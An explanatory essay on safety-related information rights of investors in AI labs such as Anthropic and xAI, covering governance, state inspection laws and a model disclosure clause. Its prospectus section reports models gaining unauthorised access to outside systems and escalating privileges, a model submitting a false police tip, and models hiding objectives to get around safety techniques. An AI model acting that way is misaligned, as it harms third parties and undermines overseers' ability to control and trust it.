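Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. According to loops, the common stockholders elected chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic created to protect its mission, elected the other four. One of the trust's seats was vacant in October 2026.

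Spark was probably better placed than any other financial investor to learn about safety, because a director who manages an investing fund can generally share board papers with it. Other holders of voting preferred stock had a say in who filled the seat, but this didn't entitle them to the director's papers.

Earlier versions of the charter also gave the preferred stockholders' director more power. Matters listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the directors. This term had been removed by October 2026, though loops thought the investors' rights agreement probably still gave the director some powers. The older wording would have been vulnerable anyway after the 2024 Delaware ruling on charters that refer to private agreements.

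Anthropic's board also set up a safety and risk committee. A Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, according to loops, who inferred Liddell's seat by elimination. The investors' director could probably have asked for the committee's papers, but would have needed to know they existed.

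### What went to the trust

The trust has up to five trustees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them as financially disinterested, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic says in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It acts mainly by choosing directors and advising the company.

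The trust was entitled to some information that ordinary investors may not have received. According to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. According to thesythesis.ai, the trust could also request an outside review of the company's risk reports.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, executives who decided to go ahead with a model after a safety review had to inform the board and the trust first. They also had to share the underlying report on the model's capabilities or safeguards, along with any internal and external feedback. The policy did not require them to share any of this with investors. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so these rules may not have applied to its 2026 models.

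The internal feedback matters most here. If a safety lead had objected during such a review, the memo could have reached the directors and trustees before the release. Spark might then have heard about the objection through its partner on the board, while an investor with a larger stake but no director might have heard nothing. At the example lab, the memo might never have got past the chief executive.

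Outsiders knew little about the trust. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's terms as undisclosed, even though Anthropic's executives were already trying to attract stock market investors. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement with its registration statement. Some private investors may have seen the agreement earlier.

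Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, investors who cared about safety couldn't assume that the trustees would ask the questions those investors would have asked.

### Amazon, Google and shares without votes

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, and its largest outside backers mostly own the one without votes:

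| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
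| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' share was created for the listing, but non-voting stakes already existed. According to the final prospectus, as cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon would own 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before counting the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Some of Amazon's stake came from notes that converted into shares when Anthropic went public. Until then, Amazon was a lender for that part of its investment, and what it could learn as a lender depended on the notes' terms.

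Directors owe stockholders disclosure when they ask for a vote, but they seldom have to ask holders of non-voting stock, who therefore miss an important source of information. The right to inspect books and records under Section 220 doesn't depend on voting rights, so Amazon and Google could have used it as stockholders unless they had waived it.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024 and didn't investigate either further. It concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. It found that Amazon's partnership didn't meet the size tests in UK merger law, so it didn't have to decide whether Amazon had such influence. Google had no director or observer on Anthropic's board, and Amazon said it had no board seat. But the authority was assessing influence over Anthropic's decisions, and a partner without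 such influence may still receive a lot of information.

Anthropic's investors, like OpenAI's, would have got their information mainly through commercial contracts. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for its chips, according to Rijo. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% during a "Breach Period". Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. To apply these terms, the partners need to know about Anthropic's revenue, its use of computing capacity and any breach of contract. None of this information depends on how a model did in its safety tests.

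Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements. Securities rules allow this for private or confidential information that is not material. The hidden terms could include a promise to warn a supplier about security incidents, but only if Anthropic considered that promise immaterial.

Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services, so their staff can test the released models. The US Federal Trade Commission's anonymised findings about access to labs' testing methods may apply to one or both companies. A partner with this access might know how Anthropic tests a model but not what happened in a particular test.

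### What Anthropic told everyone in the prospectus

If Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a safety problem to the public in October 2026, one way to test its private investors' information rights is to ask whether those rights entitled them to learn of the problem earlier.

Anthropic disclosed a lot in its IPO filing. The risk section has 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The equivalent section in Meta's filing had about 15,600 words (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

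Anthropic had legal reasons to include actual incidents in its SEC filing. American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as only a possibility when it has already happened. This may explain why Anthropic warned that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

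Four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

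This is more like an entry in an incident log than anything in the standard reports. NVCA's form wouldn't have required Anthropic to tell private investors about it. A Major Investor could have asked to inspect the log, but Anthropic could have refused, citing confidentiality.

Mills doesn't date the four incidents, but the dates would matter to anyone who invested in May. Those investors might have learned of an incident that happened before closing from the company's assurances, if they had asked for one about safety. They would have had to rely on the investors' rights agreement to learn of any later incident.

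Investors can sometimes learn of an incident from someone outside the lab. ABC News reports that, according to Philadelphia police officials, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation on 18 July 2026. The police could make this public regardless of what Anthropic told its investors. When a fault affects only a lab's own computers, there may be no outsider to report it.

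**Test results.** Anthropic disclosed that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also warned that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). As a result, the company might become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended.

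Private investors could learn some of this without any special right. Anthropic mentioned behaviour resembling blackmail in the prospectus, but it had already published a detailed test of such behaviour in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. To check Anthropic's broader conclusions, an investor would have needed unpublished scores and transcripts, which the company could probably also have withheld as confidential under the NVCA's form.

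The closest thing to a written objection that investors could see was Anthropic's statement that people "within our organization" had raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. That statement would be true whether one researcher had written a memo or hundreds had. Investors couldn't learn from it whether anyone had opposed a particular release, or how the executives had replied.

Under the standard inspection clause, a private investor could have asked for such a memo, but Anthropic could probably have refused. The board and the trust had the best chance of seeing one. The public already knew from the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September that some staff were worried, so the statement in the prospectus added little on this subject.

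### Whether the warnings were strong enough

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

The main sentence on the subject supports part of his criticism. Anthropic said in it that its own staff, outside researchers, regulators and others were concerned that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but did not give its own view of how likely this was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, and a buyer of shares would surely want to know that.

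In other passages, Anthropic warned more directly that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also said that its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that a catastrophe might cost more than the insurance industry could cover. These warnings give investors good reason to worry, but investors can't use them to compare one model with the next.

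Chakravorti objects that Anthropic's prospectus covered the harm AI could do to its shareholders but left out much of the harm it could do to everyone else. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he and Oxfam keep, and found that it mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

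A prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy shares, so some of this is to be expected. But as Chakravorti also points out, harm to outsiders can hurt shareholders through lawsuits or lost customers. Risks to outsiders and risks to shareholders are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the filing.

Anthropic does publish a broader document, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In it, the company assesses its progress towards five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety, and the trust adds a commentary. Anthropic plans to make the report public every year, so the report itself would have given private investors no advantage over the public. Chakravorti complains that the company's disclosures of this kind describe effort more than results.

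### What stockholders lost and gained

Investors lost their separate director when Anthropic went public. Shareholders now elect three of the seven directors in a general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, and the trust elects the other four. It also became harder for Anthropic to brief a favoured investor, because a federal rule called Regulation FD generally bars listed companies from giving selected investors important unpublished information unless those investors agree to keep it confidential.

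An investor that had signed the standard waiver could use Section 220 again. It might cite the incidents in the prospectus and ask for the safety and risk committee's minutes and the papers related to any action the committee took. The investor would still need some evidence of possible wrongdoing, and the committee's existence would make it harder to argue that the directors had ignored safety.

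Going public also made it easier for small investors to sue the directors. While Anthropic was private, stockholders needed 2% of its shares to sue over neglect of its public purpose, a stake worth $19.3 billion at the May valuation. Under Delaware law, stockholders in a listed company can sue with $2 million of its shares if that is less than 2%. Anthropic (2026) sold shares at $83 each in the offering that closed on 20 November, so about 24,000 shares would have been enough.

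## What investors in xAI could see

Investors in OpenAI or Anthropic who hadn't waived Delaware's Section 220 could use it when their contracts gave them no access. Investors in xAI couldn't, because a stockholder's right to inspect records depends mainly on where the company is incorporated. xAI was a Nevada corporation until February 2026, when SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought it. Nevada gives small stockholders almost no right to inspect records. Texas gives them more, but excludes most emails and messages, where staff are likely to raise safety objections.

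### From Nevada to Texas

Elon Musk's AI company began as X.AI Corp. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal, shows that it was formed on 9 March 2023. The company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. That is more than Delaware requires of its public benefit corporations.

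xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Dailymotion's summary of a CNBC report adds that xAI never published an impact report. A year after the change, Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings against OpenAI. An investor who cares about a lab's legal form should therefore check the state's records before each round.

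xAI bought X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as deals between companies under common control.

The second deal gave xAI's investors little chance to ask questions. The companies signed SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) on a Saturday and planned to complete the merger the following Monday. xAI had only one director, so there was no separate board seat for investors.

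The merger needed a majority of the preferred stock's votes, but Series A, the earliest preferred shares, had more votes per share than the later series. If each Series A share had just two votes, Series A holders would have had about 54% of the preferred vote, enough to approve the merger without any votes from the later series. An investor who objected could demand the fair value of its shares in cash but could not delay the deal.

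Investors were also unlikely to learn about legal or technical problems from the deal documents, because xAI's assurances to SpaceX covered only its organisation, its shares and its authority to merge.

### Nevada's 15% rule

Nevada has two inspection statutes (Nevada Legislature, 2026). Under NRS 78.105, a stockholder may inspect and copy the charter, the bylaws and the stock ledger, which lists registered stockholders and their holdings. The stockholder must have been registered for six months, or hold or represent 5% of the shares. It must also give five days' notice and swear that it isn't acting for a purpose unrelated to the company's business. The lawyer Rugg, comparing Nevada with Delaware, points out that anyone can get the charter and bylaws from the Nevada secretary of state, so the statute adds only access to the ledger.

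Under NRS 78.257, a stockholder may copy and audit the company's "books of account and financial statements" if it holds at least 15% of all the shares, or has written authority from other stockholders who bring the total to 15%. The company can require a confidentiality agreement, and whoever loses a lawsuit over access pays the other side's legal fees. The right doesn't apply if the company gives its stockholders a detailed annual financial statement, or has filed all its required reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission for the past 12 months.

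Suppose the example lab were a Nevada corporation. After six months, the example fund could get the charter, the bylaws and the ledger with its 1% stake, but not the accounts. It would need 150 million shares to get those, and it has 10 million. It could use the ledger to find other investors to join it. If three of the five largest investors joined with 45 million shares each, the group would have 145 million, which is still too few. With a fourth, the group would have enough, but it would get only financial records and would have no statutory right to the test results, the incident log or the written objection.

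At xAI, the 15% threshold was far higher in dollars. The company had about 3.19 billion shares at the end of January 2026, so an investor needed about 479 million. Those shares were worth $36 billion at $75.46 each, the price SpaceX offered xAI staff who wanted cash. xAI's last private round raised $20 billion, according to DFJ Growth's *xAI Raises $20B Series E*, but all the Series E shares issued by the end of January made up only 8% of the company. The example fund's $500 million would have bought about 0.2%.

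xAI's investors might also have tried California's inspection law if the company kept records there, though that law may not cover safety records.

### What Texas law adds and excludes

Under section 21.218 of the Texas Business Organizations Code, a stockholder who has held shares for at least six months, or who holds at least 5% of them, may examine company records after stating a proper purpose in writing. The right covers the company's books, records of account, minutes, share transfer records and "other records", if they are reasonably related to that purpose. A safety team's final report could be one of these other records even if no director ever saw it.

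The Texas Legislature narrowed this right with SB 29, which took effect on 14 May 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 21.218* (2026). An email, text message or similar electronic communication no longer counts as a record unless it "effectuates an action by the corporation". If the example lab were in Texas, the safety lead's memo might count if it was a separate document, but probably not if it was written in an email.

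A stockholder's one remaining argument for getting emails is that a court can order them under subsection (c). According to FindLaw's *Texas Business Organizations Code* (2024), that subsection preserves a court's power to order production for a proper purpose, regardless of how many shares the stockholder has or how long it has held them. SB 29 didn't amend subsection (c), and its exclusion of emails applies only "for purposes of" subsection (b). A court could still refuse to order emails, because ordering them would undo much of the 2025 change.

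SB 29 also lets a listed company reject an inspection demand if it reasonably concludes that the demand is connected to a lawsuit the stockholder has brought, or is expected to bring, against it. An investor that inspects first and sues later, as is usual in Delaware, could therefore give a listed Texas company a reason to refuse. The stockholder could still ask a court for an order or seek the documents within the lawsuit.

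| | Nevada | Texas | Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Six months or 5% for basic papers; 15% for accounts | Six months or 5% | Any stockholder |
| Main records | Charter, bylaws and ledger; accounts with 15% | Accounts, minutes and other related records | A fixed list, mainly board papers, minutes and annual accounts |
| Emails and messages | No | Only if they carry out a company action | Only under a strict test, or in place of missing formal records |
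| A safety report the board never saw | No | Possibly | Only under the strict test |

### Contracts with investors and lenders

xAI's contracts could have given its investors more than Nevada law did, but the merger agreement doesn't describe their information rights. It refers to a complete list of xAI's contracts with stockholders about their shares. That list is in a separate disclosure letter, which isn't reproduced in the published text. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the agreement whether xAI had an investors' rights agreement, how many shares an investor needed to qualify, or whether anyone could inspect its records.

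If xAI had used NVCA's standard terms, its accounts for the last quarter of 2025 would have been due on 14 February 2026, twelve days after SpaceX took over. Investors received shares in SpaceX, which was still private, so they might have kept a right to financial reports until SpaceX listed in June. Under NVCA's optional wording on company sales, they would have lost their inspection right at the takeover.

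Tesla, which Musk also runs, had put $2 billion into xAI, according to Fortune (2026). At the merger price, that stake was less than 1% of xAI, far too small for Tesla to demand xAI's accounts under Nevada law. Musk could see xAI's records as its president, but this gave Tesla's stockholders no right to see them.

xAI's lenders may have had stronger information rights than its stockholders. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that the company owed billions of dollars. Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to send regular accounts and to give prompt notice of defaults and major lawsuits. If xAI had agreed to such a term, it might have had to tell its lenders about a large lawsuit over Grok, its chatbot, without telling stockholders on the standard terms. The size of the debt doesn't show what xAI promised, though, and lenders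 mostly want to know whether they will be repaid, so they probably had little reason to ask for test results.

### What SpaceX disclosed about Grok

SpaceX gave the public a fairly detailed account of Grok's legal problems before it listed. In SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, filed on 3 June, the company warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carried heightened risks, including explicit images of people who hadn't consented. It also disclosed:

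- investigations in the United States and abroad into allegations that people had used its AI products to make such images, or sexualised content representing children
- proposed class actions over the same allegations
- an Irish inquiry, opened in February 2026, into how Grok's image and text tools handled personal data
- a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into how several companies, including xAI, had evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

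Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April, based on an earlier version of the filing, that the company might lose access to some markets because of the investigations. In the June filing, SpaceX acknowledged that it had already lost such access.

According to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, SpaceX's accounts also showed $530 million set aside by December for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images. The reserve covered other disputes too, so an investor who saw only the total couldn't have worked out how much the images might cost. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) classifies the matter as an AI incident, not merely a risk.

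xAI's earlier investors may have had no contractual right to any of this beyond the accounts. NVCA's standard terms don't require a company to report investigations into its products, and the merger agreement doesn't show whether any xAI investor had negotiated such a duty.

Some investors thought SpaceX should have disclosed more. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complaining that the filing left out the departures of xAI co-founders and Musk's remark in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". People who leave may have objected to something in writing, so an investor would want to ask why they left. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) warned that buyers of the public shares would have little or no voice in how SpaceX is run.

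### Could an investor reach the internal record?

The image scandal became public while xAI was still a private Nevada company, so it is a useful test of what investors could see. Fortune reported that by the time of the merger, some countries had blocked Grok over sexualised deepfakes of women. The public filings described here don't show whether xAI's staff tested the image tool before release, logged the first complaints, or argued against loosening its filters.

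An investor who first bought xAI shares in the Series E round, under an agreement dated 19 December 2025, had held them for only a few weeks in January 2026. Unless it could gather 5% of the shares, Nevada law therefore didn't entitle it to see even the stock ledger. xAI could probably also have refused a request under the standard inspection clause.

The merger then restarted the waiting period for an ordinary demand under Texas law. If this investor had owned no SpaceX shares before 2 February, it had to wait until August, unless it held 5% of SpaceX. By then SpaceX was a listed company and could use the exception for expected lawsuits. SpaceX could also argue that the records belonged to its xAI subsidiary, since section 21.218 refers to "the corporation's" records.

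From August, the investor's best chance was probably to request a written report of tests on the image tool as one of the "other records". It could give its purpose as finding out whether managers had released the tool despite knowing the danger. A request for the raw results would be harder to justify. The Federal Trade Commission can ask about xAI's safety evaluations directly, but its inquiry concerns chatbots as companions for young people, and SpaceX's disclosure of the inquiry gave investors no information about the results.

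It is less certain that an investor could see the incident log. A summary of complaints written for executives looks like an ordinary business record, but individual tickets with engineers' comments look more like the electronic communications that Texas excludes. The investor should therefore ask for any report on the causes of the incident and any count of complaints, and mention tickets only as an alternative.

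A written objection would be the hardest record for an investor to get. The ordinary Texas right wouldn't cover an objection that a researcher raised by email or in a chat channel, because an objection doesn't carry out a company action. The right might cover an executive's email approving the image tool, so the investor could get the approval without any earlier warning. The people suing over the images may have a better chance of getting such a warning, because they can request internal messages as evidence.

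## Writing a clause that covers safety records

An investor in a private lab has a better claim to safety records if the investment contract names them. The published OpenAI and xAI agreements described earlier do not, but a drafter can borrow wording from venture purchase agreements, in which companies vouch for certain facts, and from development banks' contracts, which require companies to report accidents.

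### Warranties at closing

A warranty is a statement of fact in the purchase agreement, and the company has to answer for it if it proves false. NVCA (2024) offers an optional warranty on "Generative AI", in which the company confirms that:

- it follows the licences and laws that apply to the generative AI tools it uses
- it keeps trade secrets and sensitive personal data out of its prompts, unless the tool doesn't train on them
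- it hasn't used the tools in a way that it believes would materially affect its ownership of important intellectual property.

Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* (2024) explains that investors want to protect secrets, keep ownership clear and prepare for new laws. At an AI lab, the warranty would cover an engineer pasting source code into another company's chatbot. It wouldn't cover the lab's own models, so the example lab could truthfully give it on the same day that its new model showed testers how to break into a hospital. The warranties that Foley described as new in October 2025 cover foreign investment and sensitive data, not model safety.

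Buyers of whole companies sometimes ask for more. *Acquisition Agreements* (2025), a post on DealLawyers.com, cites the law firm Wachtell on a trend towards warranties about AI and its risks. In a contract excerpted in Law Insider's *Common use of Generative AI Clause in Contracts*, a company listed the AI tools it had developed and stated that it knew of no breach or unauthorised use that had caused a "Material Adverse Effect". An investor who copied that wording would learn only of failures that had already seriously damaged the business.

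Two other optional warranties in NVCA's purchase agreement are more useful models. In one, a drug company confirms that the trial results it has given investors are "accurate and complete in all material respects". In the other, a company with environmental risks confirms that it has handed over "true and complete copies" of all its material environmental records, including reports and engineering studies. A lab could satisfy the drug company's wording while withholding its worst test results. The environmental wording would prevent that, so a drafter should combine the two.

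The fund can also use the standard disclosure warranty, in which the company confirms that it has given the investors everything they requested for their decision. If the fund requests the incident log by letter and gets nothing, the lab has to list the refusal as an exception or give a false warranty. According to NVCA, an investor may recover money under this warranty even for an innocent mistake, whereas a federal securities fraud claim requires proof of a guilty state of mind. Under NVCA's form, the fund keeps its claim even if it investigated the matter itself.

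But a warranty given at a closing on 15 January would cover nothing that happened in February. A fund that pays in stages can require the lab to repeat its warranties at each payment. If the second payment were on 15 April, the lab would have to disclose the February objection and the April incident, but customers would already have had the model for six weeks. To learn of the objection before the release, the fund needs the lab to be under a continuing duty to report.

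### Accident clauses in development finance

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, has used such duties for years. Law Insider's *Notice of Accidents, Etc* collects clauses that require a company to notify IFC or other lenders of any serious social, labour, safety, security or environmental incident. The company must describe the incident and its likely effects, explain how it will prevent another, and keep the lenders informed as it does so. One version, from a loan agreement with the shipping company Ultrapetrol, sets a deadline of three business days.

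The deadlines vary, and so does the moment when the clock starts. Suppose the example lab's incident happens on 10 April but the lab doesn't learn of it until 17 April:

| Deadline in the contract | Last day for notice |
|---|---|
| 3 days after the incident | 13 April |
| 10 days after the incident | 20 April |
| 30 days after the incident | 10 May |
| 3 days after the company learns of it | 20 April |
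| 5 days after the company learns of it | 22 April |

Under the strictest version, the lab could easily break its promise before it knew that anything had happened. OpenAI, for example, took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It is fairer to start the clock when the lab learns of the incident, provided the contract states whose knowledge counts. If only the chief executive's knowledge counts, the lab can delay the notice by not telling the chief executive.

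These clauses require the company to report only incidents that have, or could reasonably be expected to have, a material adverse effect on the business or the project. The company makes that judgement first, so the lender may never learn of an incident the company considered minor, a weakness that matters more at an AI lab.

Some lenders define incidents by their results instead. *ANEXO L Formularios de reporte de incidentes* (2026), a development bank's reporting form on a Bolivian government website, covers any death within a year of an accident and any injury that keeps a worker off work for three days or more. People can usually agree more easily on whether someone missed three days of work than on whether an accident was "material".

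IFC has also obtained regular reports as a venture investor. IFC (2014) proposed buying $5 million of Series B preferred shares in AiHuiShou, a Shanghai company that reuses and recycles digital devices. *Definitions for Exhibit C*, from AiHuiShou's contract papers, describes an annual report on the company's social, environmental and development effects. The company must follow a template attached to the contract and can change it only with IFC's consent. A lab's investors could do the same, so that the lab couldn't later drop a topic it would rather not report on. But IFC has its own environmental and social standards to uphold, and an ordinary fund might not have thought to ask for such a report.

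### What to cover and when to deliver it

A fund should ask for the safety team's own report rather than every test transcript and score. The full records would be the best evidence, but they would also include instructions for attacks, which a fund should not store. The clause should require the latest version of the report, even if it is a draft, because a lab could otherwise delay finalizing it until after the release. It should also require a list of tests that the report leaves out.

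The drafter should list incidents that an outsider could verify, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission. Any list will miss failures that nobody foresaw, so the list needs a final item covering whatever the lab reports to its board or a regulator.

Objections are harder to define. A clause that covers every critical message will include jokes and half-formed doubts, and staff will start to censor themselves. The lab can avoid a clause limited to formal memos by not writing any. A reasonable compromise is to cover any safety objection to a release if the objection reaches an officer, by whatever means.

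Test results and objections should arrive a fixed time before each release, and incident notices soon after each incident. A calendar date is the simplest trigger for delivery, because a missing quarterly report is easy to notice, but a report due on 31 March would come a month after the example lab's release. Venture investors already ask for advance notice of some events. For example, an optional clause in NVCA's investors' rights agreement requires the company to warn Major Investors, where reasonably feasible, before it acquires certain foreign ties that might stop those investors from investing again.

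A longer notice period gives the fund more time to argue for a delay, but it also makes the lab hold back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. Safety staff often test until shortly before a release, so a report due a month ahead might leave out the most important results. A lab might accept a notice period of seven days, though that gives the fund little time to argue for a delay.

### Who should read the records

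Sending safety records to all Major Investors would avoid accusations of favouritism, but the example lab might have 100 of them at a threshold of 5 million shares, and its main objection would be leaks. Some investors, such as state pension funds, may have to release documents under public records laws. NVCA's form defines such an investor as a "FOIA Party". The form also lets a Major Investor reasonably ask the company to upload its regular reports to a portfolio management platform, which is convenient for accounts but would be reckless for records of a test involving pathogens.

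A related worry is that the information could reach rivals. A fund may own part of another lab, and even a summary of test results could show how the example lab trains or protects its models. The lab could exclude investors with ties to a rival, but at the most popular labs that might exclude many of the largest funds.

An investor's board director could receive the records with less risk, but most investors have no director and would depend on what someone else's director was willing and allowed to tell them.

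The remaining option is an outside expert who reads the full records at the lab and sends the investors a short summary. The expert can understand the tests, can't take copies, and has no shares to sell. This removes most of the worry about leaks and rivals, since the investors never receive the dangerous details or the lab's methods. But experts in testing AI models are scarce, and one who hopes for other work from the lab may play down problems in the summary. So the investors should pay the expert, and both sides should agree on who it will be before the funding round closes.

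The fund should also get a certificate from a senior officer. NVCA's forms already use certificates at closing and, on request, for compliance with anti-corruption laws. A certificate is inexpensive to produce and reveals no secrets, and an officer who has to sign one has a reason to check the facts. It doesn't show how bad a test result was, so it should come with the expert's summary.

### What the lab may still refuse

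The clause has to override the standard exception for confidential information, or the lab could use that exception to withhold everything. The lab can withhold attack instructions and details of unfixed security faults from the fund, but the expert should see them.

If a company shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider, it usually loses the privilege that protects the advice, and people suing the company could then demand it. The clause can work without that advice, so it should let the lab withhold its lawyers' opinions as long as the lab gives the expert the date, author and subject of each document it holds back.

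NVCA's form lets a company that is considering a sale share privileged papers with its investors' lawyer. The company and the investors sign a "common interest" agreement, in which they promise to protect the papers together. Relying on such an agreement for safety records would be risky, because courts generally honour one only if the parties share a legal interest, and a fund that is questioning a release may soon be the lab's opponent.

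A lab might also worry that injured people will get its safety records from the expert or the fund. That could happen, but those people could usually demand the same records from the lab itself.

### What follows a breach

The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Loan Documentation* (2014) is written for banks that follow a shared set of environmental and social rules. It has the bank first help the borrower comply. If the borrower still hasn't complied after an agreed grace period, the bank may use its remedies. That makes sense for a loan that runs for many years, but at the example lab, a 30-day grace period would end weeks after the release. The grace period there should last no more than a day or two.

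A lawsuit would probably come too late, as it would after a refused inspection. A right to sell the shares back to the lab would be a stronger deterrent. But if many investors had that right, one bad incident could drain the lab's cash, so its managers would have a strong reason to hide the incident.

Payment in stages is more practical. The fund might pay $300 million at closing and promise another $200 million in June, provided the lab has delivered its safety records. Similarly, Amazon needn't buy its remaining OpenAI shares unless OpenAI has kept the promises in a separate letter. Foley reports that payments tied to milestones are spreading from drug companies to technology companies, and that disputes are increasing too. It advises objective conditions that someone can audit, such as the expert's signed receipt for each record. The fund also has to be sure that the lab has missed a condition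 before it refuses to pay. Under optional wording in NVCA's purchase agreement, an investor that fails to make a required payment has its preferred shares converted to common stock and loses its priority in a sale.

### A clause for the example lab

The fund should put the clause in a side letter, so that other investors can't vote it away. It shouldn't rely on a friendly email from the chief executive, because NVCA's investors' rights agreement cancels other agreements on the same subject unless they are side letters or main documents of the round. A clause for the example lab might read:

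> 1. At least seven days before each release, the Company will give the Reviewer the latest version of its report on the model's dangerous abilities and behaviour, with a list of any tests the report leaves out. A release means offering the model to any customer, even as a trial, or letting it work unsupervised on the Company's own systems.
> 2. If an officer learns that anyone working for the Company objects to a release on safety grounds, the Company will give the Reviewer the objection and any reply within two days. If the person objected in conversation, the officer will write the objection down and let the person correct it.
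> 3. Within three days after any safety or security employee learns of a listed incident, the Company will tell the Reviewer and the Fund what happened and how it is responding. Within 30 days, it will give the Reviewer a report on the causes. The listed incidents are: (a) someone uses a Company model to break into a hospital, bank, utility or government system; (b) a Company model enters an outside system without permission; (c) an outsider obtains a model's weights; (d) a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks fails on a released model for more than an hour; and (e) the Company reports any other safety failure to its board or a regulator.
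> 4. Within two days after receiving a record, the Reviewer will send the Fund a summary that omits names, instructions for causing harm, unfixed faults and technical methods.
> 5. On the day before each release, the chief executive will certify to the Fund that the Company has complied with this clause, and will state the number of objections and listed incidents since the last certificate.
> 6. The Company may withhold only legal advice, and will tell the Reviewer the date, author and subject of each document it withholds.
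> 7. If a record is more than two days late, the Reviewer will inform every director, and the Fund may postpone any payment it still owes until the Company delivers the record.
> 8. No duty of confidentiality prevents the Reviewer from warning a public authority about a serious danger to life.

The definition of a release includes unsupervised work inside the lab because a model can do damage before any customer has it.

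### February to April under the clause

Suppose the incident of 10 April is the hospital break-in from the Section 220 example, and that security staff learn of it the same day. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the events run like this:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | The safety lead sends the objection to the chief executive |
| 22 February | The lab gives the reviewer the test report and the objection |
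| 24 February | The reviewer's summaries reach the fund |
| 28 February | The chief executive signs the certificate |
| 1 March | The lab releases the model |
| 10 April | An intruder uses the model to break into the hospital network |
| 13 April | The lab notifies the reviewer and the fund |
| 10 May | The lab gives the reviewer its report on the causes |
| 12 May | The reviewer's summary of the causes reaches the fund |

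The fund would learn of the objection five days before the release and one day before the board meeting on 25 February. A management rights letter may let the fund address the board at a scheduled meeting if it gives reasonable notice, which is an optional term in NVCA's form. One day's notice may not be reasonable, so the fund should also phone the directors. The fund still couldn't stop the release, and the reviewer would have had only two days to read what might be a very long report.

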